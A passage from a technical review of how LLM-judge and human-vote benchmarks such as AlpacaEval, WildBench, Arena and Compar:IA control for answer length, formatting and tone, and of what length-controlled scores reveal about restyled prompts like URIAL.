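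| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3-70B, concise | 5.7 | 11.1 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3-70B, detailed | 46.1 | 50.8 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen1.5-72B, concise | 9.2 | 13.2 | 31.0 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| Qwen1.5-72B, detailed | 45.5 | 42.7 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 38.9 |

Averaged over three instructions, including one that isn't in the table, the length-controlled win rates differ from people's choices by 13.6 points, the raw win rates by 3.9, and the matched win rates by about 1.

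These figures don't justify the conclusion. The people who compared answers with the usual baseline saw answers of unequal length, while the length-controlled win rate predicts the result at equal length. If people care about length, their win rate should differ from the controlled one. The results are good evidence that people strongly preferred detailed answers to concise ones, about as strongly as GPT-4 Turbo did.

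AdapAlpaca estimates how Llama would do if GPT-4 Turbo wrote as briefly as Llama, while length control estimates how Llama would do if it wrote as much as GPT-4 Turbo. AdapAlpaca's matched baselines look like a fairer test, and against them the concise Llama answers won 7% of the time with human judges, compared with a length-controlled win rate of 26%. But when Hu and colleagues let Llama answer without asking for brevity, its raw win rate was 34%, so 26% was a fair estimate of how it would do with longer answers. For Qwen, the estimate was 31% and the result was 28%.

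Restyling studies need to choose between these questions. Length control implicitly assumes that a base model could write as much as GPT-4 Turbo without its answers getting worse, which is doubtful for a 7B model that tends to ramble. Matching doesn't need that assumption, but if restyling moves an answer from the first length range to the second, the plain and restyled answers are compared against different opponents.

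AdapAlpaca's length ranges are also wide, so a 50-word answer is compared with baseline answers that average 146 words. This may be why GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers won only 28% of the time against its own answers from the same range, when well-matched answers from the same model should win about half the time.

Dubois and colleagues considered a coarser form of matching: averaging the win rate on questions where the model wrote more than the baseline with the win rate on questions where it wrote less. This was less accurate than the regression and much easier to game. The truncation trick raised the score by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 for the regularised regression. The gain was larger because a few good answers can make up an entire group.

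### Margins and fixed penalties

*WildBench* uses a simpler rule. An answer earns 1 point if the judge calls it much better than the baseline's, 0.5 if slightly better, 0 if equal, −0.5 if slightly worse and −1 if much worse. If the winning answer is only slightly better and more than 500 characters longer, the result becomes a tie. A restyled answer judged slightly better with 600 extra characters therefore earns 0, while one judged much better still earns 1.

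The rule is easy to understand, and users can change the 500 margin. But it cancels a slight win whether the extra text is padding or a useful example, and it misses cases where length turned a slight win into a clear one. It also seems to make little difference. The rank correlation with Arena was 0.978 without the margin and 0.974 with it, even though *WildBench* chose 500 because it agreed best with human judgements among the values it tried.

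Some recent medical benchmarks charge for every character. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) adjusts each answer's score like this, with zero as the minimum:

adjusted score = score − 0.0000575 × (length − reference length)

The adjustment subtracts 0.0575 from the score of an answer 1,000 characters longer than the median for its question type, and raises the score of an answer shorter than the median. The maximum score is normally 1. The penalty per character is based on answers written at different levels of verbosity, which are better evidence about length than the natural variation that Dubois and colleagues rely on. The adjustment changed the order of the ten models. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, which wrote the most, fell from fourth to seventh, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote the least, rose from fifth to fourth.

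A fixed length penalty treats all text alike, however. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system, objects that such a penalty on OpenAI's HealthBench Professional could lower scores for including references, caveats and patient-specific warnings. The system's developers cut its average answer from 4,383 characters to 2,789. The score given by GPT-5.4 rose by 1.1 points, while the score given by Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 1.9. The developers calculate that the cut reduced the length penalty by about 4.7 points, which suggests that GPT-5.4's score before the penalty fell by around 3.6 points. The shorter answers had therefore probably lost something the grader rewarded, though *MDIA* concludes that the cut preserved the clinical content.

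A fixed penalty also assumes that the judge favours length. Lukassen and colleagues found that judges from 2026 already penalise padding, so a fixed penalty would count against it twice. The regression works better for such judges because φ can be negative.

URIAL and RIDE report mostly pointwise ratings, which need a different formula from win rates. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) adapts length control to ratings by using a linear regression to predict each rating from the method, model and answer length, then removing the length term. Anyone with the individual URIAL ratings and answer lengths could do the same. This would share the main weakness of Dubois and colleagues' method, which is that useful detail still counts as length.

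*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) instead changes the judge. It finds a direction in the judge's activations that corresponds to length and removes it, which moves the measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, slightly past zero. This method requires access to the judge's internals, which outside researchers don't have for GPT-4.

### Do judges care about length more than people do?

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, argue that anyone who wants a judge to match people should correct it only where it differs from them. Their model is roughly:

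judge's score = β × human score + γ × features of the answer

Here γ measures what the judge adds or subtracts for a feature after accounting for how much people liked the answer. The paper fits the model to six judges, using about 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena and a smaller set of human ratings. The coefficient for length was negative for every judge on both datasets, so the judges gave longer answers less credit than people did. On the Arena data, the coefficient ranged from −0.54 for GPT-4.1 to −2.05 for GPT-4.1-nano. The paper reports the same pattern for GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's judge.

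This seems to contradict Dubois and colleagues, whose correction brought AlpacaEval closer to Arena. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their own study analyses individual answers, while Dubois and colleagues compare whole models. Both results could be true if users reward length more than judges do on a typical question, but a few models tuned to write at length still do better with the judge than with users.

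*Play Favorites* (2025) uses the same tanh function for length and finds that judges rate longer answers higher. This association practically disappears once the regression includes human ratings of the same answers. The analysis can't distinguish whether longer answers really were better or people and judges shared the same bias.

Neither study varied the length of an answer while holding everything else fixed, and Maia Polo and colleagues warn that their coefficients are associations, not causal effects. Bharadwaj and colleagues found the opposite, with people choosing the longer version less often than reward models did, but they used edited answers whose extra length may have been mostly padding.

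If users reward length at least as much as judges do, a researcher who only wants to predict users' choices doesn't need to control for length, but a researcher making claims about a base model's knowledge still does.

### What length control leaves in

Restyling also adds lists, headings, bold text and a friendly tone, and the regression has no term for any of them. If the model uses more formatting in its longer answers, φ will absorb some of the formatting's effect. But URIAL's template encourages a greeting and a numbered list in almost every answer, and the effect of features present at every length goes into θ, which is treated as part of the model's quality.

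Formatting could be a larger problem than length. In the Arena data of Maia Polo and colleagues, all six judges gave bold text more credit than people did, with coefficients from 0.25 to 0.77. A restyled prompt could therefore keep its whole lead after length control even if much of that lead comes from formatting that the judge overvalues.

Developers can also aim for a high controlled score. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata et al., 2024) combined several preference-training methods, using AlpacaEval results to help decide which parts to keep. It raised the controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.9% to 51.7%. Taken literally, the 51.7% means that GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge, would slightly prefer this 8-billion-parameter model's answers to its own at equal length. The training may well have improved the model's answers to AlpacaEval's fairly simple questions, but it seems unlikely to have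 made the model as capable as GPT-4 Turbo.

*WildBench* reports a similar case. An 8B version of Llama 3 trained with SimPO had a length-controlled win rate of 44.7% on AlpacaEval, compared with 34.4% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. On *WildBench*'s harder tasks, the 70B model won. *WildBench* attributes the difference to AlpacaEval's choice of tasks and its judging prompt, and length control doesn't change either of them.

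Length control remains in use despite these limits. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses the built-in length adjustment of another benchmark, Arena-Hard-v2, to check a training method meant to keep answers short. With the adjustment, the method's score fell from 20.4 to 17.3 but stayed slightly ahead of its rivals. Dubois and colleagues note that their regression could control for other features, such as lists, as it does for length. Chatbot Arena's style control does this for rankings based on human votes.

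## Style control in rankings built on votes

Style control on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, moves some models far up or down the ranking. It is much less clear that the new ranking better reflects what the models can do.

### From votes to scores

On Arena, a visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor picks the better answer or calls a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal count towards the ranking.

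Raw win rates would be misleading here, because models face different opponents and a win against a strong one should count for more. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn paired comparisons into ratings. It gives each model a strength, β, and assumes that only the difference between two strengths matters:

chance that A beats B = logistic(β_A − β_B)

A logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit all the votes at once. A tie usually counts as half a win for each side. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on questions about scientific literature, does this by duplicating every vote and splitting the ties evenly. Arena then rescales the strengths to the usual Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

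### Four extra terms

The research group LMSYS, which then ran the site, introduced style control in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* adds four features to the regression: an answer's length in tokens and its counts of markdown headers, bold phrases and lists.

chance that A beats B = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is how strongly the votes follow that difference. For a feature f:

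z = (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B), rescaled so that one unit is a standard deviation

Dividing the difference in length by the two answers' combined length makes it relative. A reader would hardly notice a 20-token difference between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but the same difference is much larger relative to answers of 40 and 20. Before rescaling, the formula gives 20 / 1,020, or about 0.02, for the longer pair and 20 / 60, or about 0.33, for the shorter pair, so the 20 tokens count 17 times as much in the shorter pair. AlpacaEval's tanh term depends only on the absolute difference, so it doesn't make this adjustment.

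The division works less well for formatting. If one answer has no bold phrases, the ratio is 1 whether the other has one (1 / 1) or thirty (30 / 30). So when an unformatted answer is compared with a formatted one, the regression gets the same value for light and heavy formatting.

All the models share the same γ for length, unlike in AlpacaEval's regression. Sharing makes the estimate more stable, but a model whose extra words are padding gets the same correction as one whose extra words are useful.

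### What changed in August 2024

LMSYS fitted the regression with length alone, with markdown alone and with both.

| Features controlled | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

With all the variables in the regression, a length advantage of one standard deviation raises the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 56%, or about 43 rating points. The same advantage in lists raises it to less than 51%. Leaving out length more than triples the list coefficient, while leaving out markdown barely changes the length coefficient. LMSYS concludes that length was the dominant style factor and that markdown was "second order".

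These are some of the changes in overall rank:

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The first four models shared sixth place before the adjustment, but the two small ones fell well behind after it. LMSYS also describes Llama-3.1-405B as rising substantially, but it stayed sixth overall while rivals fell, and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first on hard prompts.

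Markdown affected the ranks more than its small coefficients suggest. Controlling for markdown alone moved Claude 3 Opus up eight places, while controlling for length alone moved it up two. A likely reason is that models format their answers consistently, and a model that uses more headers, bold and lists gets all three corrections. In the markdown-only fit, the three coefficients add up to 0.211, not far below the 0.267 for length.

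LMSYS warns that its analysis is "still observational", so something it didn't measure could make answers both longer and better. It gives the example of a step-by-step explanation in reply to a reasoning question. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and markdown, which would deal with this problem.

Style control has been the default view of the leaderboard on Arena, then called LMArena, since May 2025 (Huang, Wang and colleagues, *RSI Arena*, 2026). LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the style coefficients were fairly stable over time in votes from April to July of that year. But style had different effects in web search, so that ranking went back to plain Bradley-Terry by default in August 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

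### Llama 4 and the appeal of a cheerful tone

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick labelled "experimental" ranked second on Arena. With style control it ranked fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which also describes its answers as longer, more formatted and full of emoticons. Meta had released a different version to the public. Arena said that Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The released version later ranked 32nd, as *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports.

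Style control therefore lowered the experimental version by three places, while the released version ranked thirty places below it. Ranks are a crude measure, because a small difference in score can move a model many places where scores are close. The two versions may also have differed in more than manner. Still, Meta's tuning for conversation seems likely to have won votes in ways that the four features don't capture.

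In 2025, Arena tried controlling for tone by adding an emoji count and a tone label to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned the labels, sorting each model's side of a conversation into five classes from very negative to very positive. With these controls, Grok-3 and the experimental Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose. Positive tone was still strongly associated with winning when the regression left out formatting.

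Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, which Arena suggests comes from users who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. An insulting answer to "Roast me" is correct, so tone is hard to treat as style alone. Arena again warns that the analysis is observational, and a positive tone may go along with better answers.

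This extra control matters for URIAL and RIDE because controlling for only the standard four features would leave any benefit from their friendly tone in the model's score.

### The same control on other people's votes

Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, runs a ranking called Showdown, based on votes from people already using its chat application. The application occasionally shows them an answer from their current model beside one from a rival and asks which they prefer. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) controls for differences in length, markdown and loading time, and for whether a model was already part of the conversation.

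Before any adjustment, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. The ranks depended heavily on which features the regression included:

| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
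| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most when length was controlled for. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text, so the markdown control raised it four places, but the other controls cancelled this out.

Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but says that an unmeasured factor could also explain the preference. One such factor could be reasoning before answering, which makes models slower and sometimes better. If so, controlling for loading time gives reasoning models less credit than they deserve.

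A much larger study comes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 French votes on 116 models. They estimated how much the odds of winning rise with one standard deviation more of each feature:

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
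| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |

In the fullest regression, the figure for length is +8.3%, slightly below the one for bold. But this regression also includes a measure of vocabulary that falls automatically as answers get longer, so it accounts for part of the effect that would otherwise be attributed to length. Length had the largest coefficient before Zilinskas and colleagues added the language measures. They conclude that the data can't cleanly separate the effects of features that usually appear together.

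They also checked whether style control brings the ranking closer to capability tests that don't use votes. After they controlled for formatting, the ranking's correlation with each of the seven tests fell slightly. For the broadest test, the Epoch Capabilities Index, it fell from 0.717 to 0.703 across 38 models. Each of these changes could be due to chance, so they don't show that the adjustment does harm, but they also don't support the idea that a style-controlled ranking measures capability better.

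One possible reason is that stronger models also format more. A model's average use of bold, lists and headers correlated at 0.60 with its unadjusted rating. If good models tend to organise their answers well, controlling for formatting removes part of what distinguishes them. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, which seems sensible when the two can differ so much. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

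### Assistants built from one base model

Rankings of commercial models mix differences in style with large differences in knowledge. The experiment by Huang and colleagues is closer to a restyling study, because every competitor began as the same base model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Ten AI agents each spent up to six days turning it into an assistant, and people then compared the results with one another and with NVIDIA's own assistant version. These are three of the ratings, from 795 votes:

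| Assistant | No control | Style control |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's own version | 1,182 | 1,094 |
| Trained by GPT-6 Astra | 1,161 | 1,095 |
| Trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 796 | 887 |

Style control shrank the gap between the best and worst of the ten agents' models from 365 points to 208, so more than two-fifths of the apparent difference was associated with length and formatting.

Each agent then received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. The DeepSeek agent's first model wrote very short answers, with a median length of 61 tokens, and its second had a median of 508. Even with style control, the model's deficit to NVIDIA's version fell from 207 points to 35.

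That is a surprisingly large gain on a score meant to control for length. Some of it is probably real, since a 61-token answer often leaves out things the user needs. But the correction may also be too small for very short answers. On Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues found that length was far more strongly associated with winning when answers were short than when they were long. Dividing by the total length partly accounts for this, but perhaps not enough. Models can also gain without writing longer answers. Another agent's model improved by 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length.

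In the second round, the model trained by GPT-6 Astra and NVIDIA's version were practically level with style control, scoring 1,061 and 1,054. But when Huang and colleagues ran extra comparisons between the leading models, NVIDIA's version won 39 of 65 against the Astra-trained one and lost 18. The two results are compatible because the extra votes compare the answers as written, with no adjustment for style.

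### One ranking for many users

All these rankings average over people who may want different things. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, computed a separate ranking for each of 115 Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. The correlation between a user's own ranking and the overall one averaged 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model and 0.43 with Elo ratings, which change a little after each vote. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is misleading for most users.

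Noise could produce much of the low correlation. These users asked 59 questions each on average, and the dataset has 20 models, so a typical user saw each model about six times. With so few votes, even someone whose taste matched the average exactly would end up with a fairly random ranking. The large difference between the two methods also suggests noise, since Elo adjusts ratings in small steps, which keeps a handful of votes from producing extreme ratings. Simulating voters who all share the average taste would show how low the correlation falls from noise alone.

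Gârbacea and colleagues also predicted users' rankings from the topics and writing style of their questions. This reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley-Terry, compared with giving everyone the average ranking. However, they tested the predictions on only 18 users and used the same 18 to choose the design of their prediction models, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

Tastes surely differ, though this study can't establish by how much. If they do, the style coefficients are also averages, and a style-controlled score subtracts too much for readers who don't care about length and too little for those who care a lot.

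### Why paired edits point the other way

LMSYS found that length mattered most and markdown much less. But in Soumik's paired edits, LLM judges mostly showed a strong preference for markdown and a weaker or absent one for length.

Part of the explanation is that the raters differ. Maia Polo and colleagues found that LLM judges give more credit for bold text, and less for length, than Arena's voters do. This can't be the full explanation, though, because in Bharadwaj and colleagues' edited pairs, people also preferred lists but usually rejected the longer version.

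The answers also differ, which probably matters more. The extra words in a paired edit are mostly padding, while a longer answer on Arena often includes an extra example or a step that the shorter answer left out. The length coefficient estimated from votes therefore includes the value of that content.

In real votes, longer responses also tend to have more markdown. A regression has to separate the two effects, and its estimates depend on which other variables it includes. The coefficient for lists, for example, changed when LMSYS added length. A paired edit avoids this problem by changing one and keeping the other roughly fixed. It also makes a bigger change, because turning plain prose into full markdown adds headers, bold and lists at once, whereas each coefficient describes a modest difference in one of them.

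Finally, the order isn't fixed even among votes. Huang and colleagues used the same four features and the same relative differences as LMSYS, and got quite different coefficients:

| Feature | LMSYS, 2024 | Huang, first round | Huang, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

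Lists and bold had larger coefficients than length in the first round, but length had the largest in the second. Each round had only about a thousand votes, so some of this difference is noise. The first-round coefficient for length could plausibly be between about zero and 0.37. It would be unwise to use coefficients from one set of votes to correct another.

### Using the regression with an LLM judge

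The same regression can be applied to an LLM judge's verdicts. Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark built from difficult Arena prompts, has an LLM judge compare each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, and it offers the same controls for length and markdown. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a free software package, fits Bradley-Terry ratings to any set of paired comparisons, with or without style features.

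A restyling study could treat each prompt as a competitor. The base model would answer the same questions once with plain examples in the prompt and once with restyled ones, and the judge would compare each pair of answers in both orders. The study would then fit the regression with and without the style terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the restyled prompt's strength exceeds the plain one's by 0.9 without style control and by 0.4 with it. The restyled prompt would then win 71% of comparisons with the answers as written, and an estimated 60% if the answers had the same length and formatting.

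Style control only works if style varies enough within each prompt. If every restyled answer contains a list and no plain answer does, the list term has the same value in every comparison. The regression then can't separate a preference for lists from a general preference for the restyled prompt. Adding intermediate prompts would help, such as friendly examples without lists or plain examples with them. The study should also estimate the coefficients from its own judge's verdicts.

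Bradley-Terry scores may also understate the difference between two such prompts. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) studied 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted. They explain that people compare near-copies on the few details in which they differ. Two prompts on one base model are about as similar as competitors can be, and they may differ mostly in style. Reporting the direct win rate between the two prompts next to their scores would therefore be safer.

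High agreement with human votes wouldn't make style control unnecessary, because the votes themselves may favor longer answers. Across the ten models in the first round of Huang and colleagues' experiment, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.85 for Arena-Hard and 0.95 for WildBench. Those ratings were calculated without style control, and the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes.

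## Restyling results scored with length control

Papers on restyling rarely report length-controlled scores. Hua and colleagues report none for RIDE, although they cite Dubois and colleagues on judges' preference for long answers. The most direct evidence comes from *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, which scores the same prompts on MT-Bench, without length control, and on AlpacaEval 2.0, by length-controlled win rate. No restyling study appears to report style-controlled scores.

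### The same prompts on two benchmarks

The researchers started with a version of the URIAL prompt containing three restyled examples, on renewable energy, a maths word problem and deep-frying a turkey. They then added up to three more from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 questions and answers generated with GPT-4 Turbo. They tried 100 candidates for the fourth example and kept the one with the highest first-turn MT-Bench score, then searched among the better candidates for a fifth and a sixth. For Mistral, they repeated the search with another dataset, Evol-Instruct. In this table, "MT" is the first-turn MT-Bench score out of 10 and "LC" is the length-controlled win rate in percent.

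| Prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2, MT | Mistral-7B-v0.2, LC | Llama-3.1-8B, MT | Llama-3.1-8B, LC | Mistral with Evol-Instruct, MT | Mistral with Evol-Instruct, LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | 7.00 | 8.22 | 6.95 | 7.28 | 6.99 | 8.09 |
| URIAL + 1 example | 7.52 | 7.53 | 7.61 | 8.61 | 7.46 | 7.91 |
| URIAL + 2 examples | 7.47 | 7.78 | 7.77 | 8.16 | 7.69 | 8.38 |
| URIAL + 3 examples | 7.43 | 8.55 | 7.81 | 8.19 | 7.68 | 9.22 |

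The added examples raised the MT-Bench score in all nine cases, by 0.43 to 0.86 points, but lowered the length-controlled win rate in three of them. These results don't support the conclusion that much of the MT-Bench gain was due to length and that length control removed it.

Some of the MT-Bench gain would probably have been lost on AlpacaEval even without length control, because the researchers chose the examples for their MT-Bench scores. If all 100 candidates had been equally good and their scores had differed only by luck, the best would still have scored about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and that lead would disappear on new questions. The researchers used a different judge for the search, GPT-4 Turbo instead of GPT-4, but the same 80 questions.

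The changes in win rate are also small. A win rate of about 8% on 805 questions has a standard error of up to 1 point, and only two of the nine changes are larger than that. On average, the added examples raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.4 points, so there may be a small gain even after controlling for length.

The raw AlpacaEval win rate for the same answers is missing, so we can't separate the effect of length control from the effect of switching to different questions and a different kind of score. Every prompt in the table also includes URIAL's restyled examples, so the table measures the value of extra examples, not of restyling.

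### Raw and controlled win rates for the same answers

In *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) do report both win rates, but for fine-tuning data rather than prompts. They took pages from Dolma, an open collection of web text, and had a language model write an instruction that each page could answer. They kept the best-matched pairs and had Llama-2-70b-chat rewrite the pages in the style of an AI assistant. They then fine-tuned the base model Llama-2-70B on either the original pages or the rewritten ones.

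Their results show that comparing win rates across two benchmarks can exaggerate the effect of length control. On the original AlpacaEval, rewriting raised the win rate from 87.4% to 91.7%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the length-controlled win rate was 16.7% both with and without rewriting. The raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose only from 11.9% to 12.1%, so nearly all of the gain had disappeared with the change of judge and baseline, before any adjustment for length.

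Li, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, tested a purer form of restyling. They had three chat models rewrite the answers in LIMA, a set of 1,000 human-written examples, without changing their meaning. They dropped examples where a rewrite was much more or less predictable than the original, which left 407. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on either the human answers or one model's rewrites.

The table shows the gains from both papers in percentage points. It also shows the change from no examples to URIAL in the study of in-context learning.

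| Change | Judge | Raw gain | Controlled gain | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages rewritten (Nguyen) | GPT-4 Turbo | +0.17 | −0.03 | None |
| Web pages rewritten (Nguyen) | Claude 3 Opus | +3.23 | +1.43 | 44% |
| Rewritten pages instead of a chat model's own answers (Nguyen) | GPT-4 Turbo | +1.10 | +0.10 | 9% |
| Rewritten pages instead of a chat model's own answers (Nguyen) | Claude 3 Opus | +1.36 | +0.05 | 4% |
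| Human answers rewritten (Li) | Llama-3-70B | Not reported | +1.71 to +2.03 | Unknown |
| URIAL instead of no examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 | AlpacaEval default | Not reported | +5.30 | Unknown |
| URIAL instead of no examples, Llama-3.1-8B | AlpacaEval default | Not reported | +4.29 | Unknown |

Only one of the four shares is informative. Win rates of around 12% have a standard error of roughly 1 point, so only the raw gain of 3.23 points with Claude as the judge is clearly more than noise. About 44% of that gain remained after length control, or 29% on the log-odds scale, which accounts for the controlled win rates being higher overall. Even this estimate is rough, because the remaining 1.43 points are not much larger than the standard error.

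The rewriting also changed more than style. The prompt told Llama-2-70b-chat to copy text where possible and to try not to add facts, but in one case the model turned a single sentence about Apple's purchase of the music app Shazam into a long press release, with quotations attributed to the chief executives of both companies. So some of the raw gain may come from added material, some of which was probably made up.

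Rewriting shortened the average training answer from 499 tokens to 468, yet length control still reduced the gain. If the model trained on rewritten pages had written shorter answers, length control should have helped it. It may have written longer ones, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report the length of the models' own answers. The length of training answers doesn't always predict the length of a model's answers. In *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024), a model fine-tuned on the 1,000 longest answers in a dataset wrote shorter and shorter answers for most of its training, while its win rate kept rising.

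### Restyling human answers

The *SCAR* result is better evidence that restyling can help at equal length. The human answers gave a length-controlled win rate of 1.9%, and the rewritten ones gave 3.6% to 4.0%. On the full LIMA set, without the filter, the rate rose from 2.3% to between 3.9% and 4.3%.

The rewrites don't seem to have been better answers than the human ones. GPT-4 rated a sample of the human answers 3.86 for helpfulness and 4.14 for correctness, while the three sets of rewrites scored 3.75 to 3.89 for helpfulness and 3.89 to 4.11 for correctness. The rewrites also had less markdown, with 0.15 to 0.33 headings, bullets or bold phrases per sentence, compared with 0.43 in the human answers, so the gain is unlikely to come from teaching the model to format more heavily.

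Li and colleagues attribute the gain from restyling to consistency. LIMA's answers come from many people, while one model's rewrites resemble each other in sentence structure, punctuation and layout. A model can plausibly learn one style more easily than several from a few hundred examples. But the judge was also a language model and may prefer the way language models write, which length control doesn't correct for.

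Length may not be fully controlled either. In Dubois and colleagues' tests, length control did not shrink the gap between concise and detailed answers from Alpaca-7B, whose raw win rates were similarly low. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that changing only the requested length raised one 8-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29%, an increase of about a quarter. An effect of that relative size could account for any of the gains from the searched examples, which were at most 18%, but not for the doubling in *SCAR*.

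### What URIAL adds to a base model

With no examples in the prompt, Mistral and Llama-3.1 had length-controlled win rates of 2.92% and 2.99%. URIAL raised these to 8.22% and 7.28%. The gain therefore persists under length control, but the baseline had no examples at all. Plain examples would also show the model that it should answer the question, so some of the gain would probably occur without restyling.

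The same step looks much smaller on MT-Bench, where Mistral scored 6.61 on the first turn without examples and 7.00 with URIAL. The researchers found that this depends heavily on the decoding settings, which determine how a model picks each token from its predictions. URIAL's code always takes the most likely token and applies a penalty for repetition. With these settings, the base model already answers reasonably well. A study that gave the base model less suitable settings would exaggerate the value of the examples.

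URIAL helps even less over a whole MT-Bench conversation. It raised Mistral's first-turn score from 6.52 to 6.99 but lowered its second-turn score from 5.68 to 5.55, perhaps because URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions. The average over both turns rose only from 6.10 to 6.27.

The two benchmarks don't necessarily conflict, since a judge can consistently prefer one model's answers while rating them only slightly higher. If we treat the length-controlled win rates as Bradley-Terry scores, Mistral with URIAL would beat Mistral without examples about 75% of the time at equal length.

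Random SkillMix examples did better than URIAL, which is harder to explain. Three of them used without URIAL's examples gave length-controlled win rates of 12.5% on Mistral and 11.6% on Llama, while URIAL plus three carefully searched SkillMix examples reached only 8.6% and 8.2%. In the combined prompts, URIAL's examples come last, closest to the question, so the model may mostly have copied their style.

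Another possible reason is that the SkillMix answers come from GPT-4 Turbo, which is also AlpacaEval's baseline and default judge. Nguyen and colleagues mention that length-controlled win rates may favour models fine-tuned on GPT-4's outputs. Examples in a prompt could have the same effect, and the gain would remain after length control even if the answers were no more useful to people.

### Is the right style enough?

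The researchers also tested whether the content of the examples matters, by changing which answers went with which questions. These are first-turn MT-Bench scores with URIAL's three examples, not controlled for length:

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions with their correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
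| Questions with answers from the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Questions with answers from another category | 4.13 | 3.73 |

Replacing an example's answer with another from the same category, such as one coding answer with another, keeps a fitting style but makes the content wrong. Mistral scored 6.24 with these examples, lower than with no examples, so a fitting style was not enough to produce URIAL's gain.

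Style may still contribute substantially, because a mismatched pair also teaches the model to ignore the question, which could easily cancel out a benefit from style. When the researchers removed the questions and kept only the answers, the prompt retained 89% of URIAL's gain on Mistral and 83% on Llama. The model seems to learn mostly from seeing what a good answer looks like. With six examples, however, the answers alone kept only about half of the gain, so the questions mattered more in the longer prompt.

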